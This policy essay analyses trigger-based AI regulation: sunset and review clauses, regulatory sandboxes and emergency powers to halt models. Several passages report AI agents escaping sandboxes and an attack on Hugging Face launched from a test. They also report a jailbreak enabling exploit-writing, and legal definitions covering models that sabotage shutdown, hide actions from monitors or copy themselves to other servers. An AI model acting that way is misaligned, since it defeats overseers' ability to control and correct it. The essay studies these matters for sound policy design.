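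None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, but the November elections improved their chances. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House, against 173 for the Republicans, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

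80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably achievable for an AI bill but that overriding a veto would be very hard at the current level of concern. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trahan has outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of November that the full text was not yet public.

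Wiblin guesses that changing Trump's mind, or assembling enough votes to override him, would take another event at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. He wants people to draft good legislation now so that it is ready when that happens. Such a bill would work as an unofficial trigger, with public alarm as the indicator. But Congress would act on it only after the shock, and Wiblin expects the politicians deciding at that point to know much less about AI than those who work on it today. That is a good reason to enact a conditional rule beforehand, while there is time to argue about the details. The FRONTIER Act includes an emergency power and has a Republican lead sponsor, which suggests that the idea has some appeal in both parties. However, enacting even a dormant power requires the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

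## Sunset and review clauses

Wiblin expects Congress to act on AI after a shock. A law passed that way will probably contain mistakes, and so will one written calmly in advance. Legislators can prepare for mistakes by setting a date to reconsider the law. Under a sunset clause, the law expires on that date unless the legislature renews it. Under a review clause, somebody must re-examine the law, but it stays in force.

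### What happens if nobody acts

Gersen (2007) explains in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if Congress does nothing. Congress can renew a temporary law or repeal a permanent one, but either usually takes a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. A sunset clause requires the law's supporters to pass a renewal, so 41 senators can end the law by blocking it. A review clause leaves the law in force unless its opponents pass a repeal, which 41 senators can block.

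A rule can also take effect automatically unless the legislature objects. The European Commission's delegated acts work this way, and so do most American agency rules. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quick way to cancel a new rule without the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate. But the president must sign the cancellation, and presidents rarely agree to cancel their own administration's rules. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a single chamber of Congress, unlike the European Parliament, cannot cancel a rule on its own.

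| Design | If the legislature does nothing | Who needs a majority | Mistake most likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Supporters | The loss of a useful rule |
| Review clause | The rule stays | Opponents | An outdated or harmful rule |
| In force unless stopped | The rule begins | Opponents | A needless new rule |

A trigger-based law could set different defaults for the trigger and for the strict duties that apply once it is met. A review clause suits the trigger better than a sunset, because the trigger places little burden on developers while it is dormant and a sunset might remove it a year before anyone needed it. A sunset suits the strict duties, as with the 12-month limit in the hypothetical law on network break-ins. It matters who can extend these duties, because a regulator can renew them far more easily than Congress can.

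### Arguments for and against expiry

Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that legislators know more at the second vote than at the first, which helps most when the first attempt is likely to be wrong. He compares this to venture capital, where investors fund a project in stages and can abandon it at each one. He also thinks people tend to overestimate dangers they have just discovered, and that politicians can rarely resist the pressure to respond. A temporary law lets them respond without a long commitment, so he generally prefers one for newly recognised risks.

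Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), makes a similar case about financial crises, arguing that Congress legislates before anyone understands what went wrong, often by adopting proposals designed for other problems, and then takes years to correct the result. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a response to accounting scandals, required auditors to vouch for companies' internal controls, and Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms.

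Romano thinks an expiry date is not enough by itself, because busy legislators may renew a law without reviewing it. She wants the original statute to include criteria for judging its success. A panel of independent experts would apply them and recommend repeal, renewal or revision, and the legislature would vote on the recommendation even if the relevant committees preferred to ignore it. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) gives the interval in her proposal as five to six years.

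Romano adapted the idea from Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who had wanted programmes to continue if Congress did not act on the recommendation, because he feared that a minority could otherwise destroy a programme that most members supported. Romano would keep the expiry date but limit debate, so that a minority of senators could not block renewal. A president could still veto the renewal.

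Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that laws should normally have no expiry date. She points out that Congress can amend a permanent law when the evidence changes, as it did in 2008 by lifting a travel ban on foreigners with HIV. But Congress had written that ban into law in 1993, so her example also shows that a correction can take 15 years.

Her reply to Gersen on new risks is stronger. People also dislike losing what they already have, so when a familiar product turns out to be dangerous, they may see the proposed rule as the threat. Lawmakers fought for decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. Many people already use AI at work, so the public may well demand too little regulation instead of too much, and a sunset would then make matters worse.

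Kysar's best-known objection is that expiring laws encourage repeated lobbying. Each deadline brings interest groups back to Congress, where members can collect campaign contributions and other favours in return for renewal. One lobbyist said of temporary tax breaks that "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage". A member of Congress, asked why these breaks were not permanent, replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" By then, Congress had been repeatedly renewing a research tax credit for almost three decades.

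These examples concern tax breaks, whose beneficiaries want renewal. Many AI companies would instead want a strict rule to lapse, so they would need only enough allies to block a renewal vote. Their lobbying might cost less than Kysar's theory suggests, but be more likely to succeed. However, she relaxes her presumption against sunsets for emergency and experimental laws, and a first attempt to restrict dangerous models could be both.

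An expiry date can also undermine the evidence meant to inform the second vote. Kysar notes that a company may put off a costly change if it expects the rule to expire. A developer that needed several years to protect its model weights from foreign intelligence services might wait out a two-year law, and legislators would then learn little about what the duty costs or achieves. Sunsets therefore work better for duties that companies can take on quickly, such as reporting.

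*Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) criticises many experimental laws, which try out a rule for a limited time, for being so poorly designed that they limit what anyone can learn from the results. A good experiment would be hard to arrange for frontier AI. Illinois will require audits and California does not, but comparing the two states would reveal little because the same companies operate in both. A legislature could at least collect data on incidents and security for a year before a duty begins, so that reviewers have a baseline.

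### Two expiry dates

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture of certain semi-automatic rifles and other "assault weapons" for civilians, with a ten-year sunset. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, and President Bush had said he would sign an extension. But the extension was an amendment to another bill, which the Senate then rejected. House leaders never held a vote, and the ban lapsed that September without Congress having to decide whether it had worked. This was close to what Breyer had feared, since the law expired even though a Senate majority had voted to extend it and the president was willing to sign an extension.

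Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Romano thinks it included a sunset partly because members of both parties were uneasy about those powers, so party discipline alone could not guarantee its passage. Most of the temporary provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After an intense debate and a short extension, Congress renewed most of them in March 2006 and made the majority permanent.

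Congress kept an expiry date for Section 215, which let investigators demand business records, and extended the provision several times. Meanwhile, the government used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public found out only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked the details. The provision lapsed briefly in 2015 before Congress renewed it in a form that ended bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, when the two chambers failed to agree on an extension.

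The sunset eventually forced a change, but only after a leak had revealed to voters what they were renewing. Reviews of AI law could have the same weakness if the most important evidence concerns models that companies use only internally.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return if the temporary one lapsed, which could explain why the two laws fared so differently. In 2004 House leaders could accept a return to the older gun laws. In 2006 few leaders in either party wanted to go back to the surveillance rules from before the attacks. If a temporary AI law lapsed and left developers almost unregulated, a president who disliked regulation could easily accept that. The law's supporters would have a better chance of renewal if the fallback were something companies also disliked, such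 as heavy liability for damage.

The wider record of sunsets is mixed, and two cases are too few to show how they usually end. Gersen describes a tax credit for hiring that Congress extended and made permanent despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire. About half the American states passed general sunset laws from 1976 onwards, but these soon fell out of favour because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. Jones and Quandt (2025), in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, find that such laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. Otherwise, they say, expiry dates become symbolic.

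### How often AI laws come up for review

The EU and California both rely mainly on review clauses. The EU entries in the table describe the version of the AI Act adopted in 2024. The last column is based on the assumption that AI capability doubles every four months, which is roughly the recent estimate of the doubling time for leading models' time horizons.

| Provision | Interval | Who reviews | What must follow | Doublings per interval |
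|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices and list of high-risk uses | Every year | The Commission | A report to the Parliament and the Council | 3 |
| EU AI Act as a whole | By August 2029, then every four years | The Commission | A public report, with proposed amendments if necessary | 12 |
| EU AI Act, Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold | Five years from August 2024 | The Parliament and the Council, after a Commission report | The power renews itself unless either objects | 15 |
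| SB 53, main definitions | Every year, first by January 2027 | California's Department of Technology | A report to the legislature | 3 |
| Great American AI Act (2026 draft), block on some state laws | Three years | Congress | The block ends unless Congress renews it | 9 |

None of the reviews in the EU or California has to lead to changes. The Commission decides for itself whether amendments are necessary, and it also enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so it is partly judging its own work. Romano would want outside experts to do the review. Some parts of the Act are also hard to update. Winter and Bullock point out that the EU wrote into the statute its focus on models rather than the companies that make them. If a review found that this was a mistake, the EU would need a new law.

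The American draft is unusual because the provision that would expire is a limit on regulation. If Congress did nothing, the states would regain their powers, so the companies would have to win a majority to renew the limit. In May 2025 the House passed a block on state AI laws that would have lasted ten years, or 30 doublings, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

If the length of tasks that the best AI models can complete doubles every four months, a two-year review comes after six doublings and a five-year sunset after 15. If the best model could complete one-hour tasks when a law passed, it could complete 64-hour tasks by the review and 32,768-hour tasks, or about 16 years of full-time work, by the sunset. Nobody has shown that the trend will last that long, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. If the length doubled only once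 a year, the review would come after two doublings and the sunset after five.

Acting on a review takes more time. The AI Act entered into force 40 months after the Commission proposed it, or ten doublings at the faster pace. The Digital Omnibus, which delayed some of the Act's duties, took eight months, or two doublings. A yearly review is therefore of limited use if each correction needs new legislation.

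### Review by date or by indicator

A fixed review interval is too long if progress is fast and needlessly short if it is slow. A law could instead require a review whenever the longest time horizon of any model had quadrupled since the last review, and at least every two years. Reviews would then take place every eight months if that horizon doubled every four months, and every two years if it doubled once a year. The two-year limit would also ensure a review if the measurement failed, as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The main practical difficulty is that a thorough review can take most of eight months, so under fast progress the reviewers might barely finish one report before starting the next.

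An unreliable indicator does less damage when it triggers a review than when it triggers strict duties. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary report, so by the earlier formula even weak evidence of danger justifies a review. Ending a duty because an indicator is at a safe level requires much better evidence.

A date offers more legal certainty than an indicator because companies at least know when the law might change, though in neither case do they know how. The certainty an indicator offers also depends on who announces that the condition has been met. Gangur, in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (2025), sorts event-based sunsets by how much certainty they offer. The most certain are formal ones, where a public authority announces the event in an official source of law. Semi-formal ones also depend on a public authority, but any transparent publication will do. Non-formal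 ones may depend on private bodies or on information that is not public, and Gangur questions whether they are legal. A duty that ended as soon as METR published a certain number would probably fall into this last group.

Ranchordás argued in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015) that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in step with society, which makes them more certain in the long run. Romano doubts that expiry dates disrupt business much in finance, where most plans are shorter than the time before a law expires. The American derivatives regulator was itself subject to a sunset clause, and the industry kept inventing new products. Romano accepts that drug research would be different because it takes many years.

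AI development involves both short-term and long-term planning. A company can adjust its tests or release plans within months, but a secure data centre takes years to build and pay for. A review triggered by an indicator would do little harm to either, provided that the law gave companies notice before any duty changed. If an indicator could end a security duty overnight, companies would be discouraged from building the data centre, so a fixed date several years away is the better choice for such duties.

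## Regulatory sandboxes

Legislators can also learn about a rule by relaxing it for a few companies and watching what happens. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a new product under supervision for a limited time, often on real customers, with some rules relaxed. Programmers use the same word for an isolated computing environment, like those some AI agents escaped in 2026, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news article on the EU's sandbox rules, describes regulatory sandboxes as a way to observe dangerous systems in digital isolation, although the rules allow tests in real-world conditions.

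### The British scheme, step by step

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Firms can now apply at any time by describing their product and how they would test it. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, the agency aims to give a first answer within two or three weeks, and a panel of senior officials then takes another 8 to 12 weeks to decide. Firms cannot appeal. The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* reports that the FCA has accepted more than 200 firms from over 630 applications.

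The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* require a product that falls within the agency's remit, is genuinely new and would benefit consumers. The firm must also be ready to test it and must need the FCA's support.

Each firm accepted into the sandbox gets a case manager and agrees with the FCA on the tools it needs. The Global Entrepreneurship Network's *FCA Regulatory sandbox* lists restricted authorisation (in effect a licence that covers only the test), individual guidance, waivers of particular rules, and letters promising no enforcement action. The FCA says the sandbox "is not a regulatory exempt space", and a firm that wants to test a regulated activity must still be authorised or registered first.

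Tests are small and short, which limits the damage if a product fails. Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, report that customers must either be financially sophisticated or give informed consent, and that the firm must cover their losses. The FCA can add other safeguards, such as extra capital or a human adviser who checks automated financial advice.

In the early rounds, a test lasted six months. The FCA learned about the product through the firm's regular reports during the test and its final report. Firms then often applied for permanent authorisation. A firm's test plan has to include acceptance criteria, the results that would count as success. These are the closest thing in the scheme to a trigger, but meeting them does not change any rule. The firm and the FCA decide together what happens next.

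### Evidence from finance

In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied whether the FCA's sandbox helps young firms raise money. They collected data on the capital British financial technology firms raised from the start of 2014 to mid-2019, by which time the FCA had admitted 118 firms in five rounds.

The FCA picks firms that look innovative and well prepared, and investors probably like the same firms, so comparing sandbox firms with the rest of the industry would be misleading. The main comparison therefore uses only firms that the FCA admitted at some point. It measures the change in a firm's fundraising after it enters against the change over the same period at firms that had not yet entered. All of them passed the same selection, so the difference is more likely to come from the sandbox itself.

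After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital over two years, or roughly $700,000 each, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The researchers found no sign that early entrants had followed a different trend before they entered, or that a firm's observable characteristics predicted when it entered. They also found an increase of about 15% when they compared sandbox firms with outside firms of similar age, industry and location whose chief executives were of the same sex.

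This is careful work, though less convincing than a randomised trial. A firm may apply just as it is preparing to look for investors, and matching on four characteristics does little to control for product quality.

The effect was strongest in the first six months and no longer statistically significant after a year. Since a test lasted about six months, investors seem to have rewarded firms for being admitted, before anyone knew the test results. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission works as a certificate of quality.

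A firm can attract investors with a product that harms its customers, so raising capital does not show that the product is safe. The study did not measure harm to customers, and Cornelli and colleagues said it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and patented more, but these are also benefits to the firms.

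### What regulators learn, and what they certify

Hilary Allen, a law professor and longstanding critic of sandboxes, reviews their first decade in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). Her central point is that there is some evidence that sandboxes help the firms in them, but none on whether they improve regulation or whether the resulting products benefit anyone else.

Allen doubts that regulators learn much. Firms volunteer for a sandbox, so officials do not observe companies that already comply with the law or those that claim it does not apply to them. The regulator also has a stake in the success of the firms it chose. Officials could learn most of the same things by talking to firms, without relaxing any rule. She cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, which found that regulators can usually answer the questions a test raises without running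 it live. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs.

Cornelli and colleagues' results give her argument some support. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less from entering a sandbox, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from case officers' advice, which a regulator can give without waiving any rules.

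Allen also draws on Doug Sarro's research on cryptocurrency trading platforms in Canada, which casts more doubt on using sandboxes to discover new dangers. Sarro found that regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one from traditional finance, or after it had hurt enough consumers to embarrass the regulators. They also kept overseeing platforms through sandbox arrangements long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox.

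Allen doubts that generative AI is useful enough to justify relaxing protections, and cites errors such as a model's failure to count the letter r in "strawberry". This part of her case is weaker now that models have improved a great deal, but her objections about learning do not depend on how good the models are.

Brown and Piroska accuse the FCA of "riskwashing", which, by analogy with greenwashing, means making a product look safer by superficially assessing its risks. A trial with a few selected customers cannot reveal what a product would do to the financial system if millions used it. Outsiders cannot see the discussions between the FCA and the firm. By the end of the trial, FCA officials have helped design the product, so they cannot judge it independently.

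Their argument is about the scheme's design, and they do not show that sandbox products harmed more people than other products did. The FCA declined to answer their detailed questions, so they relied on its public documents and secondary sources. But the funding data make their charge harder to dismiss, because investors apparently did treat admission as a sign of approval.

Brian Knight of the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, argues in *Fintech Sandboxes* (2021) that sandboxes show regulators the industry's latest developments, help firms design products that comply with the law, and benefit consumers through competition. These benefits are plausible, though the British funding study did not test for them. In *The Sandbox Paradox*, however, Knight and Trace Mitchell warn that admitted firms may gain a privilege over their competitors, and a 15%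 advantage in fundraising seems to be one.

### AI sandboxes in late 2026

Governments have copied the idea for AI, but they relax quite different things.

| Scheme | Stage | What it can relax | Length of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Each member state needs a sandbox by 2 August 2027 | Fines under the Act, if the firm follows the agreed plan in good faith | Set in each plan |
| Utah | First agreement signed in 2024 | State rules or penalties named in each agreement | 12 months for Doctronic |
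| Texas | In force since January 2026 | State laws and licensing rules, with some exceptions | Up to 36 months |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Proposed by the government in October 2025 | Rules in sectors such as health and transport | Temporary |
| SANDBOX Act, United States | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Federal regulations | Two years, renewable up to ten |

European sandboxes mostly give companies supervised help with compliance. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) gives the original deadline for setting up sandboxes as August 2026 and notes that only Spain had one running in August 2025. The revised deadline falls four months before the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems begin, so a company that enters a sandbox late will have little time to use what it learns.

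The Commission issued detailed rules in November 2026, and Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026) reproduces the reasoning behind them. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing. Rejected applicants can appeal, unlike in Britain. Authorities choose projects partly by how much regulators would learn from them. Leaving a sandbox does not count as approval of the product, which partly addresses the concern about riskwashing, but authorities are supposed to view the exit report favourably and use it to speed up the product's assessment.

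Spain has produced the clearest result so far. It admitted 12 high-risk systems to its sandbox pilot in 2025, and that December its AI agency drew on the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. Jalakas, in *A small market can be a competitive advantage*, says the pilot finished in June 2026. The guidelines may help many other companies, but they explain the existing law and do not show whether it should be looser or stricter.

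Marcelin also warns that companies may seek out the least demanding national sandbox. In December 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for all kinds of sandboxes, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The principles are set out in a recommendation, and *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal for it as non-binding.

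Utah negotiates regulatory relief with one company at a time. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists three agreements by January 2026. ElizaChat offers a mental-health app for teenagers, Dentacor helps diagnose dental conditions, and Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The relief can be modest. ElizaChat, for example, gets 30 days to fix the problem if its app enters conversations reserved for licensed therapists, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

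Doctronic's agreement goes further by letting the company's system renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for up to 90 days at a time. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state's AI office with concerns, including that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day, notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. A sandbox is supposed to apply expertise to a new product, so leaving out the state's own medical experts was a poor start.

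The agreement runs until January 2027, so its main results are still to come. Banta (2026) reports in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* that Utah's AI office is also using its tests to study where the state needs more regulation. A sandbox can therefore lead to stricter rules as well as looser ones.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would do the most to weaken existing rules. Companies would ask the White House science office for waivers, and if the agency responsible for a rule did not answer in time, it would be treated as having consented. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls this an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The think tank opposes the bill, but its concern about scope is reasonable. A trigger-based law can bring protections into force when a regulator fails to respond, whereas this bill could remove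 them, and an agency with too few staff would lose rules because it fell behind.

### What a sandbox could add to a trigger-based law

Sandboxes are most useful for deciding when to loosen a rule. Suppose a state requires a doctor to approve every prescription renewal. It could let a company test an AI system that renews prescriptions without that approval. Before the test, the state would set one error rate that would justify changing the rule for everyone and another that would end the test. The first would be a trigger for relaxing the rule, based on evidence from real patients. Sceptics of regulation would have a way to remove a needless requirement, and its supporters would know what evidence they had agreed to accept.

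The test has to be large enough to rule out rare serious errors. If a test of n cases finds none, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Deseret News (2026) reports that Doctronic gave Utah's regulators a comparison of its AI with human clinicians on 500 urgent-care cases. Even if a test of that size found no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing prescriptions, and the company made the comparison itself.

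Keeping a sandbox test small protects the people in it but limits what anyone can learn from it. A small test can still reveal common errors, but it is likely to miss rare disasters. It also misses harm that appears only at scale, such as the damage from a flaw in a model that many products share.

A slow test may also be out of date when it ends. At the recent pace of progress, leading models' time horizons double three times during a 12-month test. If the company replaces its model halfway through, some of the evidence concerns a system that nobody uses any more. If it keeps the old one, regulators learn about a product that its competitors have overtaken. Wolf-Georg Ringe, whose case for AI sandboxes Allen quotes, argues that sandboxes can adjust faster than a law like the AI Act. A sandbox's own terms can, but the law still has to change afterwards. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's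 *Testbed Europe* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that constant experimentation makes the AI Act a less stable environment.

Sandboxes are much less useful for dangers that arise while a developer trains a frontier model or uses it internally. The EU's legal definition of a sandbox includes developing and training a system, so an authority could in principle supervise that stage. The EU's AI Office may also set up a sandbox, which could cover products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. But that sandbox would give priority to small and medium-sized companies, and few frontier developers are that small.

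A more basic problem is that sandboxes attract companies by relaxing rules, and few rules currently restrict training or internal use. A developer with an alarming internal model would gain little by applying and might attract unwanted attention. Existing sandbox safeguards would not help much either. A regulator can limit a payment app to a thousand customers and make the firm repay their losses, but a customer limit does not contain a model used only inside the company, and nobody can compensate the public for stolen weights. A successful trial with customers would also provide almost no evidence about whether the same model could speed up the company's own AI research.

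Frontier AI regulators could still use letters promising no enforcement to encourage developers to disclose near misses. A regulator could promise not to fine a company over an internal incident if the company reported it quickly, gave inspectors access and fixed the cause. The company's safety duties would stay in place. The promise would need a limit for serious or repeated failures, or companies could use it to excuse failures in advance.

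## Emergency powers to halt an AI model

An emergency power to halt an AI model is the most drastic response a trigger could bring into force. It lets officials order a developer to stop running, selling or training a model once they find a grave and urgent danger. The power is created in advance because some incidents are serious enough that officials will want to stop a model the day they hear about them.

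In the United States and Britain, emergency powers designed specifically to halt an AI model are still only proposals. In 2026, the US government acted twice against Anthropic using laws written for other purposes.

### Two improvised interventions

Early in the year, Anthropic refused to drop its rules against using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Defense Department responded by moving to label the company a supply-chain risk. Procurement law provides this label for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or use for spying. It can bar a company from government contracts, but everyone else can keep using its models.

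Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* calls the designation retaliation. According to Dom Alberto's *Why the Anthropic Recall Changes Everything We Know About AI Regulation*, an unsigned online article, Anthropic went to court, and in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the ban and called the government's conduct retaliatory. A preliminary injunction blocks a measure while the case continues, so it did not settle whether the designation was lawful. California responded with the governor's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which told the state's chief information security officer to review new federal designations, so that state agencies could keep buying from a company if the officer found its designation improper.

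In the second intervention, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic launched them in June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, as Maldonado (2026) explains in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, so it took both models offline worldwide. Hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain lost access without warning.

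The department had learned of a jailbreak that would supposedly let Fable 5 find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models on the market could produce the same results. After about 18 days of negotiation, the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 went back only to about 100 vetted American institutions.

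Officials had presented their evidence orally, and the two sides settled through private letters. Neither side published a standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. White House adviser David Sacks reportedly claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, while Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that produced a harmful result. Outsiders still cannot tell whether this was a false alarm.

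Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that the government should have disclosed the jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it, and escalated only if the fix failed. The software industry usually handles security flaws this way, and it works well when nobody is exploiting the flaw yet. But it depends on the company cooperating, and it would be too slow if attackers already had the jailbreak.

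The suspension came about ten days after President Trump's executive order set up a voluntary review of new models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the threat of immediate export controls lies behind the review. Once a government has used such a threat, companies will take it seriously even if the government does not repeat it.

A month later, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised proposals for a federal "kill switch" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thought the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to use it in the wrong way. The Fable 5 case gives some support to his second prediction but counts against the first, since officials took down a model within days of its launch.

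### From the finding to the inquiry

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), written for such emergencies, would make officials follow a fixed sequence. Before acting, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. A model causes one if its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The term also covers conduct that need not hurt anyone, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding an action from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

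This definition is both too narrow and too broad. The Secretary could not act on a test showing that a model can help make a biological weapon, because nothing has happened yet. But a customer-service agent that pursued some trivial unintended goal would qualify.

The bill might not cover the two events its sponsors had in mind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that they pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and to the capabilities that led Commerce to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill excludes conduct during structured testing and covers only systems a company offers to third parties. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the attack began inside a test and used a model OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could answer that agents are no longer in a structured test once they have broken out of it, but the model was still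 unreleased. A jailbreak that lets a user misuse a model is also not clearly a covered incident. The Secretary could extend the bill by rule to more companies and systems, but could not add to the list of incidents.

Two other designs depend on a forecast rather than a past event. In November 2026 Governor Newsom unveiled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which a California state agency prepared with help from outside experts. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the proposal would let officials halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.

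Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill with a more specific test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

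The standard of proof is how sure officials must be that the danger exists. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. That is far too high for a severe danger if one accepts the earlier calculation, in which acting is worthwhile once the probability exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the extra harm from failing to act on a real danger. But F grows every day that the model stays off.

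Suppose a halt costs the developer and its users $50 million a day and would prevent $10 billion in damage if the danger is real. The halt is worth ordering if it costs less than $10 billion times the probability that the danger is real. A three-day halt costs $150 million, so it is worth ordering at any probability above 1.5%. A 90-day halt costs $4.5 billion, so the probability must be above 45%. The law should therefore require modest evidence at first and stronger evidence for each extension. This also suits investigators, who know little on the first day.

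California's "compelling evidence" standard seems to require strong proof when officials still know little. The Kill Switch Act sets no standard of proof. A high standard protects companies from a hostile official, and Anthropic's experience shows why they might want that protection, but a low standard would also protect them if orders lasted only a very short time.

Once officials have made their finding, they must choose what to order. The California proposal calls for the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The Kill Switch Act calls for action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, with options ranging from suspending particular accounts to shutting the model down. It would also have the Secretary consider requiring companies to be able to move their customers to a backup system or an earlier version of a model, which would have helped the hospitals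 that lost Fable 5. The terms on which Mythos 5 returned show that the government could have used a narrower remedy than a worldwide blackout.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer would halt its own model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the bill gives Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check this through audits or inspections. Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day.

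These powers work only if the company can stop its model. The California proposal would require developers to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, covering training runs and autonomous agents as well as public access. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, independent bodies would regularly test that a model could not resist the procedure or copy parts of itself to other servers. The state would step in only when a company could not or would not act. The power to give orders can stay inactive, but companies would have to pay for these preparations from the start.

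Thierer worries that companies would treat such requirements as a "false baseline of safety" and do no more than the law requires. This concern is reasonable for safety standards in general but seems weaker here, because companies have rarely competed on how well they can shut down their own products.

Court review can come before or after an order to halt a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule, but the rule also has merit. If it applied to export controls, the department would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable 5 while the model was still running. The rule would not always mean a long wait, since federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally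 for up to 14 days.

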